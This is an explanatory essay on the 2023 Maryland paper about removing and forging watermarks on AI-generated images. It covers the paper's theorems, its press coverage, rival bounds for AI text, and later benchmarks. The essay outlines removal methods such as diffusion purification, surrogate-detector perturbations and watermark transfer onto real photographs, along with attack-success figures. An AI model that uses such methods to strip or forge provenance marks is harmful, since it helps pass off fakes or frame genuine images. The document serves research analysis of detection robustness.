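# How researchers and the press received Saberi and Feizi's study of AI-image watermarks

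## The 2023 paper and how the press reported it

A watermark for AI-generated images is a signal that a program adds to a picture during or just after generation so that other software can recognise the picture as machine-made. In September 2023, seven computer scientists at the University of Maryland argued that attackers can strip these signals from AI images and forge them on real photographs. Their paper, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan et al., 2023), gave a mathematical proof that one class of watermark is vulnerable and described practical attacks on others. Within a week, the magazine Wired had reported that the group broke every watermark it tried. Other outlets repeated this claim, sometimes in stronger terms than those in the paper. The researchers who responded in print, two of them from the same university, mostly disputed the implications of the attacks,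 not the attacks themselves.

### Detectors, errors and scores

The watermarks at issue here are for machines to read, unlike a logo across a stock photograph. Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*, from August 2023, compared this kind of watermark to a barcode: a program slightly shifts the colours of small clusters of pixels in a pattern that software can detect but most people cannot see. Other methods build the pattern into the process that creates the image, so no unmarked original exists. The pattern usually depends on a secret key. A detector takes an image and the key and returns a confidence score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which an image counts as watermarked.

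Such a detector can make two kinds of error. Its evasion error is the share of watermarked images that it misses, and its spoofing error is the share of unwatermarked images that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers the spoofing error but raises the evasion error. Both errors happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause either one deliberately. An attacker might try to make the detector miss a fake so that it passes as a photograph or, in an example from Saberi and colleagues, try to get a real obscene picture flagged as an AI company's product to embarrass the company.

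Because error rates change with the threshold, researchers like to use a score that doesn't depend on it, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked image gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A stricter measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of watermarked images the detector catches when it may flag only a small, fixed share of clean ones.

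Saberi and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure, but a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing when no false flags are allowed. Suppose a detector scores ten watermarked images and ten clean ones. The watermarked images all score between 60 and 90, nine of the clean images score below 50, and the tenth scores 95. Every watermarked image beats nine of the ten clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.9. But an operator who can tolerate no false flags has to set the threshold above 95, where the detector misses every watermarked image. It could catch them all if the operator allowed one false flag in ten clean images. For a platform that handles a million genuine photographs a day, even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 wrongly labelled pictures a day, so performance at low false-positive rates is what matters in practice.

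The researchers also sorted watermarks by how much each one alters a picture, and much of the later confusion in the press came from this step. They measured the distance between marked and unmarked versions of the same image by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Four methods scored between about 4 and 7, and the researchers called them low-perturbation. They called StegaStamp, which scored about 17, and Tree-Ring, which scored about 118, high-perturbation.

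A viewer may not notice a large distance between two images. A photograph shifted a few pixels to the left is far from the original by this measure, although it looks the same. Tree-Ring is a more extreme case. It works inside the image generator, so the marked image may be a different picture from the one the same request would otherwise have produced. The two are then far apart, but neither has to look tampered with, and the viewer sees only one of them.

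### The paper and its moment

Mehrdad Saberi, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and Soheil Feizi wrote the paper with four colleagues: Keivan Rezaei, Aounon Kumar, Atoosa Chegini and Wenxiao Wang. They posted it on 29 September 2023 and presented it as a poster on 8 May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. Nearly all the coverage relies on remarks by Feizi, an associate professor.

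Saberi and Feizi prove that diffusion purification limits any detector of low-perturbation watermarks. In this attack, the attacker adds random noise to an image and has an image-generating model remove it, which keeps the sum of the detector's two error rates, for missed watermarks and false alarms, above a certain floor. The attack largely fails against high-perturbation watermarks, but they report that small changes designed to fool a stand-in detector for these watermarks also fool the real one. They also show that an attacker who can get a watermarking system to mark an image of the attacker's choosing can transfer the mark to real photographs. Finally, they prove that detectors that look for traces of AI generation instead of a watermark can become more resistant to noise only by becoming less accurate.

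The paper drew much of its attention because it appeared just as governments and companies had settled on watermarking as a remedy they could point to. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including a promise to build tools, such as watermarking, that would let people recognise machine-made content. In August Google DeepMind released a test version of SynthID, which puts an imperceptible mark into the pixels of an image. Pushmeet Kohli, a head of research at DeepMind, said the mark survives resizing and changes to colour and contrast.

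Specialists had already been cautious about watermarking. Hany Farid, who works on digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, had told Scientific American that it was a "mitigation strategy" and compared it to a front-door lock, which adds some protection even though a burglar can break it. Florian Kerschbaum, a data-security researcher at the University of Waterloo, said in the same article that nobody could predict how reliable it would become. Other research had also reached conclusions similar to the Maryland paper's. A group from the University of California, Santa Barbara and Carnegie Mellon University had just shown that generative models can remove invisible marks, a result that Saberi and colleagues credit as concurrent work, and Feizi had co-written a paper earlier in the year that came to a similar conclusion about AI text.

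### What Feizi told reporters

"We don't have any reliable watermarking at this point," Feizi told Kate Knibbs for her Wired article of 3 October 2023. "We broke all of them." Feizi used the phrase "no hope" specifically about low-perturbation watermarks. Two days later, The Millennial Source's *AI watermarking may not be all that effective, after all* (2023) quoted both remarks together without that restriction, so "no hope" seemed to apply to all watermarks.

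Some press reports also took "all of them" to cover more than the team had tested. DailyAI's *AI image watermarks don't work, and probably never will* (2023) reported that the team had tested every existing technique. The paper's main comparison covers six, and the appendices add a seventh, MBRS. All seven come from the open literature, and the paper's survey of earlier work lists at least one other method, SteganoGAN, that the team did not attack. Breaking all seven is still a striking result and a fair reason to doubt an eighth, but the seven are only a sample of existing methods. Afifi-Sabet made a different error in *We broke them all*, an article for TechRadar, by crediting diffusion purification with defeating today's watermarks in general. The researchers say that this attack does not work on high-perturbation marks, which is why they needed another one.

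Feizi made stronger claims to other reporters, including about the future. The Verge quoted Feizi on watermarking the output of generative models: "This problem is theoretically impossible to be solved reliably." The department reposted the passage as the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. In Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, Feizi said that low-perturbation techniques "will never be able to become a reliable approach". Feizi also disputed the milder defence that an unreliable watermark still provides some information, saying, "But the argument here is that it actually provides zero information."

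In the paper's last paragraph, the seven authors write that designing a robust watermark is "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task". They say it would need a large enough perturbation, a pattern that an ordinary classifier cannot easily learn to detect, and resistance to noise carried over from other watermarked images. Each requirement addresses one of their own attacks. Tech Brew quoted the sentence and remarked that Feizi sounded more pessimistic than the paper. Afifi-Sabet also quoted it, as a small sign of hope.

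The comment to Tech Brew about low-perturbation marks is close to what the group proved, though whether "never" holds depends on how small the perturbation is and how much damage to the picture an attacker will accept. The proof does not support the comment to The Verge if that comment means watermarks in general. The theorem gives a meaningful lower bound on the errors only when marked and unmarked images are close together. The authors call their bound vacuous for high-perturbation marks, where the evidence comes from experiments with two methods.

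Feizi kept making the argument into 2024, by then in the context of elections. In TRAILS's *Don’t Count on Watermarking to Prevent Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Election Chaos*, a Washington Examiner article that a research institute at the university republished, Feizi warns that "adversarial actors" such as China or Iran could strip marks from AI images or inject them into real ones. The article says the study removed "the vast majority" of watermarks. It also conflates watermarks with content credentials, the records of origin and editing that Adobe, Meta, OpenAI and others attach to a file as metadata. Saberi and colleagues did not test metadata, which can go missing without any attack on the pixels and has different weaknesses from a mark inside the picture. By March 2024 the same doubts had reached text watermarks, and MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks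 from AI-generated text* (2024) described marks that attackers could remove or copy.

### The replies

Knibbs also spoke to people with other views. Farid told Wired that nobody expects watermarking to be enough on its own, but that robust watermarking is part of the solution. Yuxin Wen, then a doctoral student at Maryland, said that whether the paper was a setback depended on what people had hoped watermarks would do. Tom Goldstein, a professor in Feizi's department, saw watermarks as harm reduction. In his view, although skilled attackers will always get through, a system that catches unsophisticated fakes is still worth having.

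Wen and Goldstein had a reason to defend the field, because with John Kirchenbauer and Jonas Geiping they wrote the paper that introduced Tree-Ring, one of the two high-perturbation watermarks that Saberi and colleagues attacked. However, they accept that determined attackers succeed, so their argument does not depend on Tree-Ring surviving. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*, a conversation between Goldstein and other academics led to a 2024 contest that tested robustness by inviting researchers anywhere to remove invisible watermarks from AI images.

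The two harshest outside voices in Wired both dismissed watermarking as ineffective, and both had commercial interests. Ben Colman runs Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting AI-generated media and would face competition from a watermark that worked. Bars Juhasz co-founded Undetectable, which helps people get past AI detectors. Juhasz's opinion is worth little as independent testimony, but the company's existence suggests that people will pay to evade detection.

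Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, replied a little later in VentureBeat's *Invisible AI watermarks won't stop bad actors*, which opened with Feizi's remarks to Wired. She called watermarks a "really big deal" for people who want to be honest about where their images come from. Artists want credit, consent and payment, and developers want to know what has gone into their training data. Mitchell said that only some users are bad actors, and only some of those have the skill to disturb a watermark. Her point about honest users holds whatever attackers can do, but her point about skill is weaker, because one skilled person can build a removal service that thousands of unskilled people use.

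Feizi and Goldstein also disagree about how many images attackers actually treat. Suppose 1,000 AI images carry a watermark and attackers have removed it from 100. The detector catches the other 900 and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 real photographs. A flagged image is then AI-made in 900 cases out of 910, and an unflagged one is real in 990 out of 1,090, so the detector still provides a lot of information. "Zero" would be correct only if the detector flagged AI images and real photographs equally often, an AUROC of 0.5. For the whole stock of images, that would happen only if attackers had removed the watermark from nearly all the AI-made ones.

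But suppose somebody washed the 100 images because they were the political forgeries. The detector then misses every picture that anyone was worried about. And once forgers can put marks on genuine photographs, a flag on a disputed news picture proves very little. Feizi was talking about those pictures, and for them the phrase exaggerates something true. Goldstein and Mitchell were talking about the rest. Srinivasan (2024) took a position closer to Goldstein's in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, an explainer for the Brookings Institution, arguing that a motivated actor can degrade a watermark but that watermarks are still more accurate and harder to erase or forge than the other ways of identifying AI content.

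### Visible marks, and the case of SynthID

Two errors in the coverage do more harm than a loose headline. One concerns the word "high-perturbation". Wired and Tech Brew both took it to mean visible, and "low-perturbation" to mean invisible; Tech Brew wrote of "the actually visible watermarks". But the full title of the Tree-Ring paper describes its marks as "invisible and robust", and the title of the StegaStamp paper includes the phrase "invisible hyperlinks". The reporters' mistake is understandable, because Saberi and colleagues note that earlier work calls low-perturbation marks "imperceptible or invisible", and they write that high-perturbation methods make "notable changes" to an image, which readers will naturally take to mean visible changes. Only the table of measured distances makes clear that the division is numerical.

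The mistake changes what the paper implies. Under the paper's definition, a high-perturbation watermark can change an image greatly by numerical measures, remain invisible, and fall outside the theorem. Tree-Ring is such a mark. A different attack defeated it, but no proof shows that every similar mark must also fail against that attack. If high-perturbation meant visible, designers would have to choose between visible marks, which anyone can crop out, and invisible marks, which, under the theorem, an attacker can remove. Farid had told Scientific American that an effective mark must be imperceptible so that people cannot easily remove it, and the press's reading would have permanently ruled out that approach.

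Some readers also came away believing that University of Maryland researchers had a watermark that was very hard to remove. The university's *Researchers Say Current AI Watermarks Are Trivial to Remove*, an extract from an Engadget article, mentions a team there with a watermark that is nearly impossible to remove, and The Millennial Source attributed such a watermark to part of the same research team. The paper by Saberi and colleagues proposes no watermark. The most likely candidate is Tree-Ring, by Goldstein and Wen, which was among the watermarks that Feizi said the group had broken.

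The other serious error concerns SynthID, the product that most readers would have had in mind. Its name appears nowhere in the paper, including the appendices and references. Feizi nevertheless told The Register by email that the findings showed the current approach of "Google and other tech giants" was "not going to work". Inquirer Technology's *Study says watermarking AI images doesn’t work* (2023) relayed the email on 4 October. The authors told The Register that they had not analysed Google's or OpenAI's systems, "but our attacks are able to break every existing watermark that we have encountered". Neither company answered The Register's request for comment.

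Reporters guessed at how the paper's categories applied to SynthID, and they disagreed. Tech Brew reported that Feizi and his coauthors classed systems like SynthID as low-perturbation, while The Verge presented SynthID as an example of the "high perturbation" methods. Placing it in either class would require measuring the distance between marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures, and the paper contains no such measurement for SynthID.

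Feizi was therefore inferring that the result extended to Google, though he had some basis for it. The theorem holds for any detector, secret or public, so if SynthID's marks are small in the measured sense, the bound applies even if Google keeps its detector private. Outsiders could not learn whether the marks are that small from the paper or from Kohli's assurance that a human sees no change. The edits Kohli listed were also the ordinary kind that happen as people share a picture, and Google itself had said that SynthID "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". A mark can survive cropping and recolouring and still fail against someone who sets out to remove it, so Google's claim and the Maryland results could both be true.

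## What was proved about AI images and AI text

The proof in the Maryland group's image paper rests on the idea that if an attacker adds enough random noise to a watermarked picture, the result could equally well have come from an unmarked one, so no detector can tell the difference. Saberi and colleagues used this idea to derive a formula for the total error that any detector must make after diffusion purification. Six months earlier, four of the seven authors had helped publish a similar formula for AI-written text. By the time the image paper appeared, other researchers at Maryland had already answered the text result with arguments that apply only partly to images.

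### How noise hides a small mark

The theorem depends on two quantities. The first is the distance between a large collection of unmarked pictures and a large collection watermarked with a particular key, which Saberi and colleagues measure by the Wasserstein distance, W. If every unmarked picture is paired with a watermarked one and changed into it, W is the average size of the change under the pairing that makes this average smallest. Size is measured by the same pixel distance as before. The second quantity is ᾱ ("alpha-bar"), the share of the original signal's variance that survives when the attacker adds noise. At ᾱ = 1 the picture is untouched, and at ᾱ = 0 only noise remains.

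Once the attacker adds random noise, an unmarked picture could turn into any of a whole cloud of noisy pictures, densest around a faded copy of the original. Its watermarked partner has a cloud of the same shape a short distance away. Where the clouds overlap, a noisy picture could have come from either, and a detector can only guess. For bell-shaped noise, the overlap depends only on the distance between the two centres divided by the spread of the noise. Averaging over all the pairs gives a limit in terms of W. The generative model then removes the noise, but it has only the noisy picture to work from, so it cannot bring back a distinction that the noise has erased. For any detector, therefore:

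evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) )

Here erf is the error function from statistics, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A detector is useless if its evasion and spoofing errors add up to 1. For example, a detector that never flags anything has an evasion error of 1 and a spoofing error of 0, and one that decides by coin toss has 0.5 for each. A lower bound near 1 therefore means that no detector can do much better than these, while a bound near 0 rules out nothing.

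Some illustrative values help. At ᾱ = 0.8 the bound becomes 1 − erf(W/√2), which is the share of a bell curve lying more than W standard deviations from its centre. That is about 0.32 for W = 1, 0.05 for W = 2 and 0.003 for W = 3. If W is 1 and a detector never flags an unmarked picture, it must miss at least 32% of the watermarked ones. More noise raises the bound:

| Distance W | ᾱ = 0.8 | ᾱ = 0.5 | ᾱ = 0.2 |
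|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 4.19 | 0.00003 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The first three distances are invented. The last is the average distance that Saberi and colleagues measured for RivaGAN, the watermark that changed images least in their main comparison.

### How much the image theorem guarantees

With RivaGAN's distance and ᾱ = 0.8, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. To raise the guaranteed error to about 0.3, the attacker has to replace four fifths of the signal's variance with noise. Even an invisible mark can produce a large distance, because small changes add up. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values, and changing each by a hundredth of its full range gives a distance of about 4.4. A detector that knows the key can combine the faint evidence from all those values, and the random noise largely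 cancels in the total.

Saberi and colleagues nevertheless describe the bound as considerable at realistic distances. They may be right, because their measured distances are only upper limits on W. They compared each picture with its own marked version, and a different pairing might give a smaller average distance. They did not compute W itself, which requires a lot of computation. If the measured figures are close to W, though, the bound is considerable only under heavy noise. The theorem also applies to the best possible detector, and real detectors can fail under much less noise than the theorem needs to guarantee failure. The group's success against low-perturbation marks is therefore mainly an experimental result.

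For high-perturbation marks, the bound provides practically no guarantee. At the distances measured for StegaStamp (about 17) and Tree-Ring (about 118), it is zero to four decimal places even at ᾱ = 0.2. An attacker can instead add the noise to the picture's latent representation, a compressed internal version of it, and the same formula then applies with distances measured there. The bound still provides no useful guarantee for these two marks, whose latent distances are about 118 and 53 respectively.

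The theorem also assumes that every picture has gone through the attack, including the unmarked ones, but a platform mostly receives ordinary photographs that nobody has purified. Software that flagged every picture with traces of purification would catch all the purified AI images and leave ordinary photographs alone. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the software's spoofing error on *purified* photographs would be 1. But it would be detecting purification, not a watermark, so it would wrongly flag real photographs that people had cleaned up with an AI denoiser.

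The theorem also does not guarantee that the attacked picture still looks good. At ᾱ = 0 the bound reaches its maximum because the original picture is gone, and the model's output is unrelated to it. How much noise an attacker can add without ruining the picture depends on how well the model repairs the damage, which can only be determined by testing.

Feizi told Tech Brew that low-perturbation methods will never be reliable. The proof supports "never" in one respect, because it covers every detector, including future ones and those that use the secret key. Better denoising models should also let attackers add more noise without spoiling the picture. But all this applies only to marks whose distance, W, is small compared with the noise an attacker can add. Feizi's remark is a fair summary of the theorem when W is 1 or less, but the four marks that the team classed as low-perturbation had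 measured distances of about 4 to 7, and for them the remark is a forecast that relies on experiments.

### A concurrent proof, and the case for Tree-Ring

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, reached a closely related result, first posted in June 2023. Their attacker also adds noise and has a model rebuild the picture. Instead of bounding the sum of the two errors, they bound the miss rate separately for every false-positive rate:

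miss rate ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − LΔ/σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the most the watermark may change a picture, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. L is the factor by which the attacker's representation of the picture stretches or shrinks the watermark, and it equals 1 if the attacker adds the noise directly to the pixels.

This version is more useful to a platform, which can tolerate very few false flags. At a distance of 1 and the noise level at ᾱ = 0.8, the sum of errors had to be at least 0.32. Under the same conditions, a detector that may flag only 1% of unmarked pictures must miss at least 63% of the watermarked ones. At a distance of 2, that minimum falls to about 5%, so this guarantee also weakens quickly as watermarks get larger.

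Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on picture quality, which Saberi and colleagues do not. If a model can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, it can do nearly as well starting from the watermarked version. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation equal to the size of the mark and the model fails once in a million attempts on the unmarked picture, it fails at most about 0.3% of the time on the watermarked one. This guarantee depends on how well the model restores the unmarked picture. Zhao and colleagues say that worst-case guarantees for modern generative models are usually out of reach, so someone has to check the quality of the restoration picture by picture. For a mark of size 4.19 in pixel space, noise with a standard deviation that large would also leave only about 5% of the signal's variance.

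They hope to ease this by choosing a representation that shrinks the watermark, and they report that neural encoders shrank all the existing watermarks they examined. Saberi and colleagues, using a different encoder, measured larger distances in the latent space than in pixel space for four of the six watermarks in their main comparison. This suggests that the choice of encoder matters, but it does not refute the first finding, because distances in the two spaces are not directly comparable.

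The two groups disagreed about what designers should do next. Zhao and colleagues recommended moving to "semantic" watermarks such as Tree-Ring, which may change a picture a great deal as long as its content stays similar. Tree-Ring had withstood their attack, though they called the approach imperfect because the mark becomes "somewhat 'visible'". Saberi and colleagues answered with their surrogate attack, which defeated Tree-Ring. Much of the disagreement is about what the attacker has. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' proof has only watermarked pictures and knows nothing about the watermarking method. A surrogate attack needs a large collection of pictures carrying the same mark. Saberi and colleagues say an attacker could gather one from the internet, while Zhao and colleagues treat this requirement as repeated access to the image generator. Such a collection should be easy to find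 for a popular generator, but an attacker who wants to remove the watermark from one picture made by an obscure generator may not have one.

More recent work still relies on the removal proof, but for a narrower claim than "no hope". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a paper on conflicts between watermarks and file metadata, cites the proof as evidence that determined attackers can weaken a watermark, but treats watermarks as surviving ordinary editing.

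### The lab's earlier bound for text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well the best possible detector could tell AI text from human text. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that the AI produces a text in the set and the probability that a human does. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

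A detector is in effect a choice of which set of texts to flag, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates, and remembering that no detector catches more than 100%, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, for example, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% of AI essays while accusing fewer than 1% of honest students requires a TV of at least 0.89.

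The second theorem in the image paper, the one about classifiers that work without a watermark, has the same shape. It caps the accuracy of a classifier whose verdicts must survive noise of size σ, and the researchers allow a verdict to change with some small probability, the error tolerance α. When α is zero, their bound becomes

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + ψ − ψ²/2, where ψ = erf( W / (2√2·σ) )

This is the text formula with ψ in place of TV, because ψ is an upper limit on the total variation that remains after the noise. W is now the distance between real and fake pictures in the classifier's internal representation. If a classifier has to withstand noise twice as large as W, ψ is about 0.2 and the best AUROC is again 0.68. Raising the tolerance to 1%, the value the researchers use, increases that only to 0.69. The theorem allows for an accurate classifier that small disturbances can fool.

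For text, it is hard to tell whether TV is actually small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as language models improve, and they support this with two experiments. In a toy language where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true source. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the web text it imitates, and the estimated distance fell as the model grew. To make that estimate feasible, they merged the vocabulary into five groups of tokens (words or pieces of words). Merging can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates.

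A watermark is meant to make AI text different from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV can then be high and the bound close to 1, so their theorem alone does not show that text watermarks fail. Their argument also depends on paraphrasing. If a machine rewords a passage much as people would, a watermark detector must either miss the machine's versions or flag the people's. Paraphrasing therefore creates overlap in text, as noise does in images. The image theorem is stronger in this respect, because anyone can calculate how much overlap a given amount of noise creates, whereas the overlap between human and machine paraphrases is an assumption about the paraphraser.

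### Replies: more text, more pictures

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but argued that it leads to too pessimistic a conclusion, because a detector often has more than one text to examine. For example, one post from a Twitter account gives little evidence of whether the account is a bot, but hundreds of posts can give enough. If the posts are independent, the total variation between collections of posts from the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. To reach an AUROC of ε, the best detector needs on the order of (1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − ε)) samples. Ignoring an unknown constant, an AUROC of 0.95 takes about 75 samples at TV = 0.2 and about 300 at TV = 0.1. Extra text never helps if the two sources are identical, but that is the only exception.

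They tested the idea by giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed normal distributions, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so rebuilding the training data in pairs may have helped in some other way.

Sadasivan and colleagues replied that sentences in one document are not independent, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do have a second formula for dependent samples, in which the amount of text needed grows with the strength of the dependence, but it does not change the situation of a student with only one essay.

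The same reasoning applies to an account that posts many AI images. By the formula in Theorem 1, a batch of pictures with watermarks of equal size behaves like one large picture whose distance grows with the square root of the number of pictures. Nine purified pictures with a distance of 1 each count as one with a distance of 3, and at ᾱ = 0.8 the guaranteed error drops from 0.32 to 0.003. But the reply doesn't help a newsroom with a single disputed photograph, because Theorem 1 already covers detectors that use every pixel of it.

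Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, defended watermarks in particular. Four of them, including Goldstein, also designed Tree-Ring. In their text watermark, a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model favours green tokens. The detector tests whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A paraphraser who doesn't know the rule tends to reuse some phrases, so a slight surplus survives, which becomes conclusive if the text is long enough. If chance alone would make 25% of tokens green, paraphrased text has 31%, and the detector requires a surplus of four standard deviations, it needs roughly 830 tokens. If the surplus is half as large, it needs four times as many.

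They also recruited 14 graduate students, offered prizes, and asked them to reword watermarked passages to remove the watermark. The detector still recognised the reworded text after processing about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

Sadasivan and colleagues reported lower detection rates than Kirchenbauer and colleagues, but the two sets of results are compatible because Sadasivan's team used a stronger attack and much shorter passages. They had a machine paraphrase passages of about 300 tokens up to five times. After two rounds, the detection rate at 1% false positives was below 50% in every setting they tried. It fell below 10% when they picked whichever version had the worst detection score. The repeated paraphrasing also lost some content, as human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases from the main tool kept the content well. Kirchenbauer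 and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently motivated attackers can break a watermark.

This reply applies only in part to a single image. A larger image, like a longer text, gives the detector more places to look for traces of the watermark, but there is no way to get more of an image that already exists. A designer can instead make the watermark stronger from the start, which increases W so that the theorem no longer applies to it.

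Kirchenbauer and colleagues also objected to the text theorem on the grounds that language models choose words with pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knew the seed could predict the output, and a human would almost never write exactly that text. TV is then close to 1, and the theorem places almost no limit on detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without the seed, and that an evader can randomise the seed. This answer is convincing for ordinary AI text but weaker for a watermarked service, where the company holds the key and the user cannot change it. There, the case against watermarks again rests on paraphrasing. Theorem 1 for images avoids the problem because it already allows the detector to know the key, and the randomness that matters is the noise the attacker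 adds afterwards.

How much these results matter depends on what detection is used for. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, notes that even limited detection can curb some kinds of misuse, but fully preventing a targeted fake-news campaign by motivated actors requires a strong detector.

In March 2024 Feizi spoke about text watermarks in milder terms than those used for images the previous autumn. A team at ETH Zürich had worked out the approximate rules of five text watermarks by querying the models many times. The team could then forge the marks about 80% of the time and strip them about 85% of the time. Feizi told MIT Technology Review that the findings confirmed that the known weaknesses extended to the most advanced chatbots and underscored "the importance of exercising caution" in large-scale deployment. Nikola Jovanović,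 one of the Zürich researchers, still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI content. Neither position depends on the total-variation bound, because the Zürich attacks exploit rules that an outsider can learn. A watermark with rules that are harder to learn might resist them.

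## Tests of the attacks by the authors and by others

Saberi and colleagues' theorem guarantees very little at the distances they measured, so their claim to have broken the watermarks depends on experiments. Other teams have since repeated parts of those experiments with more images, stricter scoring and newer watermarks. They also found that generative models can erase many watermarks. The surrogate attack, which Saberi and colleagues used against the two strongest watermarks, has worked less well when other teams have tried it.

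### The 2023 experiments

The team tested diffusion purification on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and on watermarked copies of them. Tree-Ring cannot mark an existing photograph, so for that method they generated pictures from simple captions that named ImageNet categories. They tried three noise levels and ran each watermark's own detector on the results, which gave these AUROC scores:

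| Watermark | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| DwtDct | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| WatermarkDM | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| MBRS | 0.914 | 0.614 | 0.536 |
| StegaStamp | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

At the medium level, the detectors for the first five marks did little better than guessing. With only 100 pictures in each class, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order of the five means little. The drop in detection is still far too large to be chance, and it is much larger than the theorem guarantees. If the noise schedule in the paper runs over the usual thousand steps, about two thirds of the signal's variance remains at the medium level, and the guaranteed minimum total error for RivaGAN is under 1%.

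The abstract calls the changes to the pictures minimal, which understates them. On SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, purified copies of images with the first five marks scored between 0.72 and 0.75 at the medium level and between 0.63 and 0.66 at the heavy level. The authors say that heavy purification may alter images too much for some uses. The changes may not matter to a forger, because a fake has to look real but doesn't have to match the image before purification. They would matter more to someone removing the mark from an artist's picture to resell it.

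For StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, the team trained a stand-in detector on 15,000 images, half of them watermarked, until it could tell marked from unmarked more than 99.8% of the time. They then looked for small changes that fooled the stand-in and checked whether the same changes fooled the real detector. The attack tried to lower the scores of marked images and raise those of unmarked ones. Changing each colour value by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (2/255) cut Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the detector ranks most unmarked images above the marked ones.

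StegaStamp was much harder to remove. Its AUROC was still 1.000 at 4/255 and 0.923 at 8/255. It fell to 0.492 only at 12/255, a change the authors say may leave visible artifacts. Feizi's "We broke all of them" therefore covers both a watermark that was removed with almost no damage to the image and one that was removed only with some damage.

The press did not pick up a result in the appendix that helps defenders. If a platform purifies every suspect picture before running the detector, Tree-Ring's AUROC under a 4/255 surrogate attack rises from 0.035 to 0.891. Under an 8/255 attack it rises only to 0.531, so the attacker can counter this defense with a slightly larger change. The defense uses the same purification that erases fainter marks. Blurring, compressing or purifying a picture again did little to recover a mark that purification had already removed.

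### A stricter score

The first large retest came from the same university as the original study. For *WAVES*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran 26 attacks on three watermarks, using 5,000 pictures from each of three datasets. Their co-authors included Wen and Goldstein, who had defended watermarks to Wired. The watermarks were StegaStamp, Wen and Goldstein's own Tree-Ring, and Stable Signature, which Saberi and colleagues had not tested. Stable Signature involves retraining the last stage of an image generator, the decoder that turns the model's compressed representation into pixels, so that every picture the generator produces carries the mark.

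An and colleagues left RivaGAN, WatermarkDM and the two DwtDct methods out of the main comparison because earlier work, including the 2023 results of Saberi and colleagues on faint marks, had already shown that they were weak. They did test DwtDct and MBRS in an appendix, and found both vulnerable to regeneration.

Their main score is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which they report alongside eight measures of image quality. They reject AUROC because it can be high even when detection is poor at false-positive rates this low. Tree-Ring's AUROC of 0.976 after medium purification, in the 2023 table, therefore does not establish near-perfect resistance. If the scores of marked and unmarked pictures follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC catches only about 38% of marked pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A test with 100 clean pictures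 could not have measured this directly, because one false positive in 100 is already a rate of 1%.

These are some of the benchmark's detection rates, averaged over the datasets and over several strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion regeneration, once | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.943 |
| Diffusion regeneration, four times | 0.443 | 0.000 | 0.909 |
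| Surrogate, with unmarked images from the same generator | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
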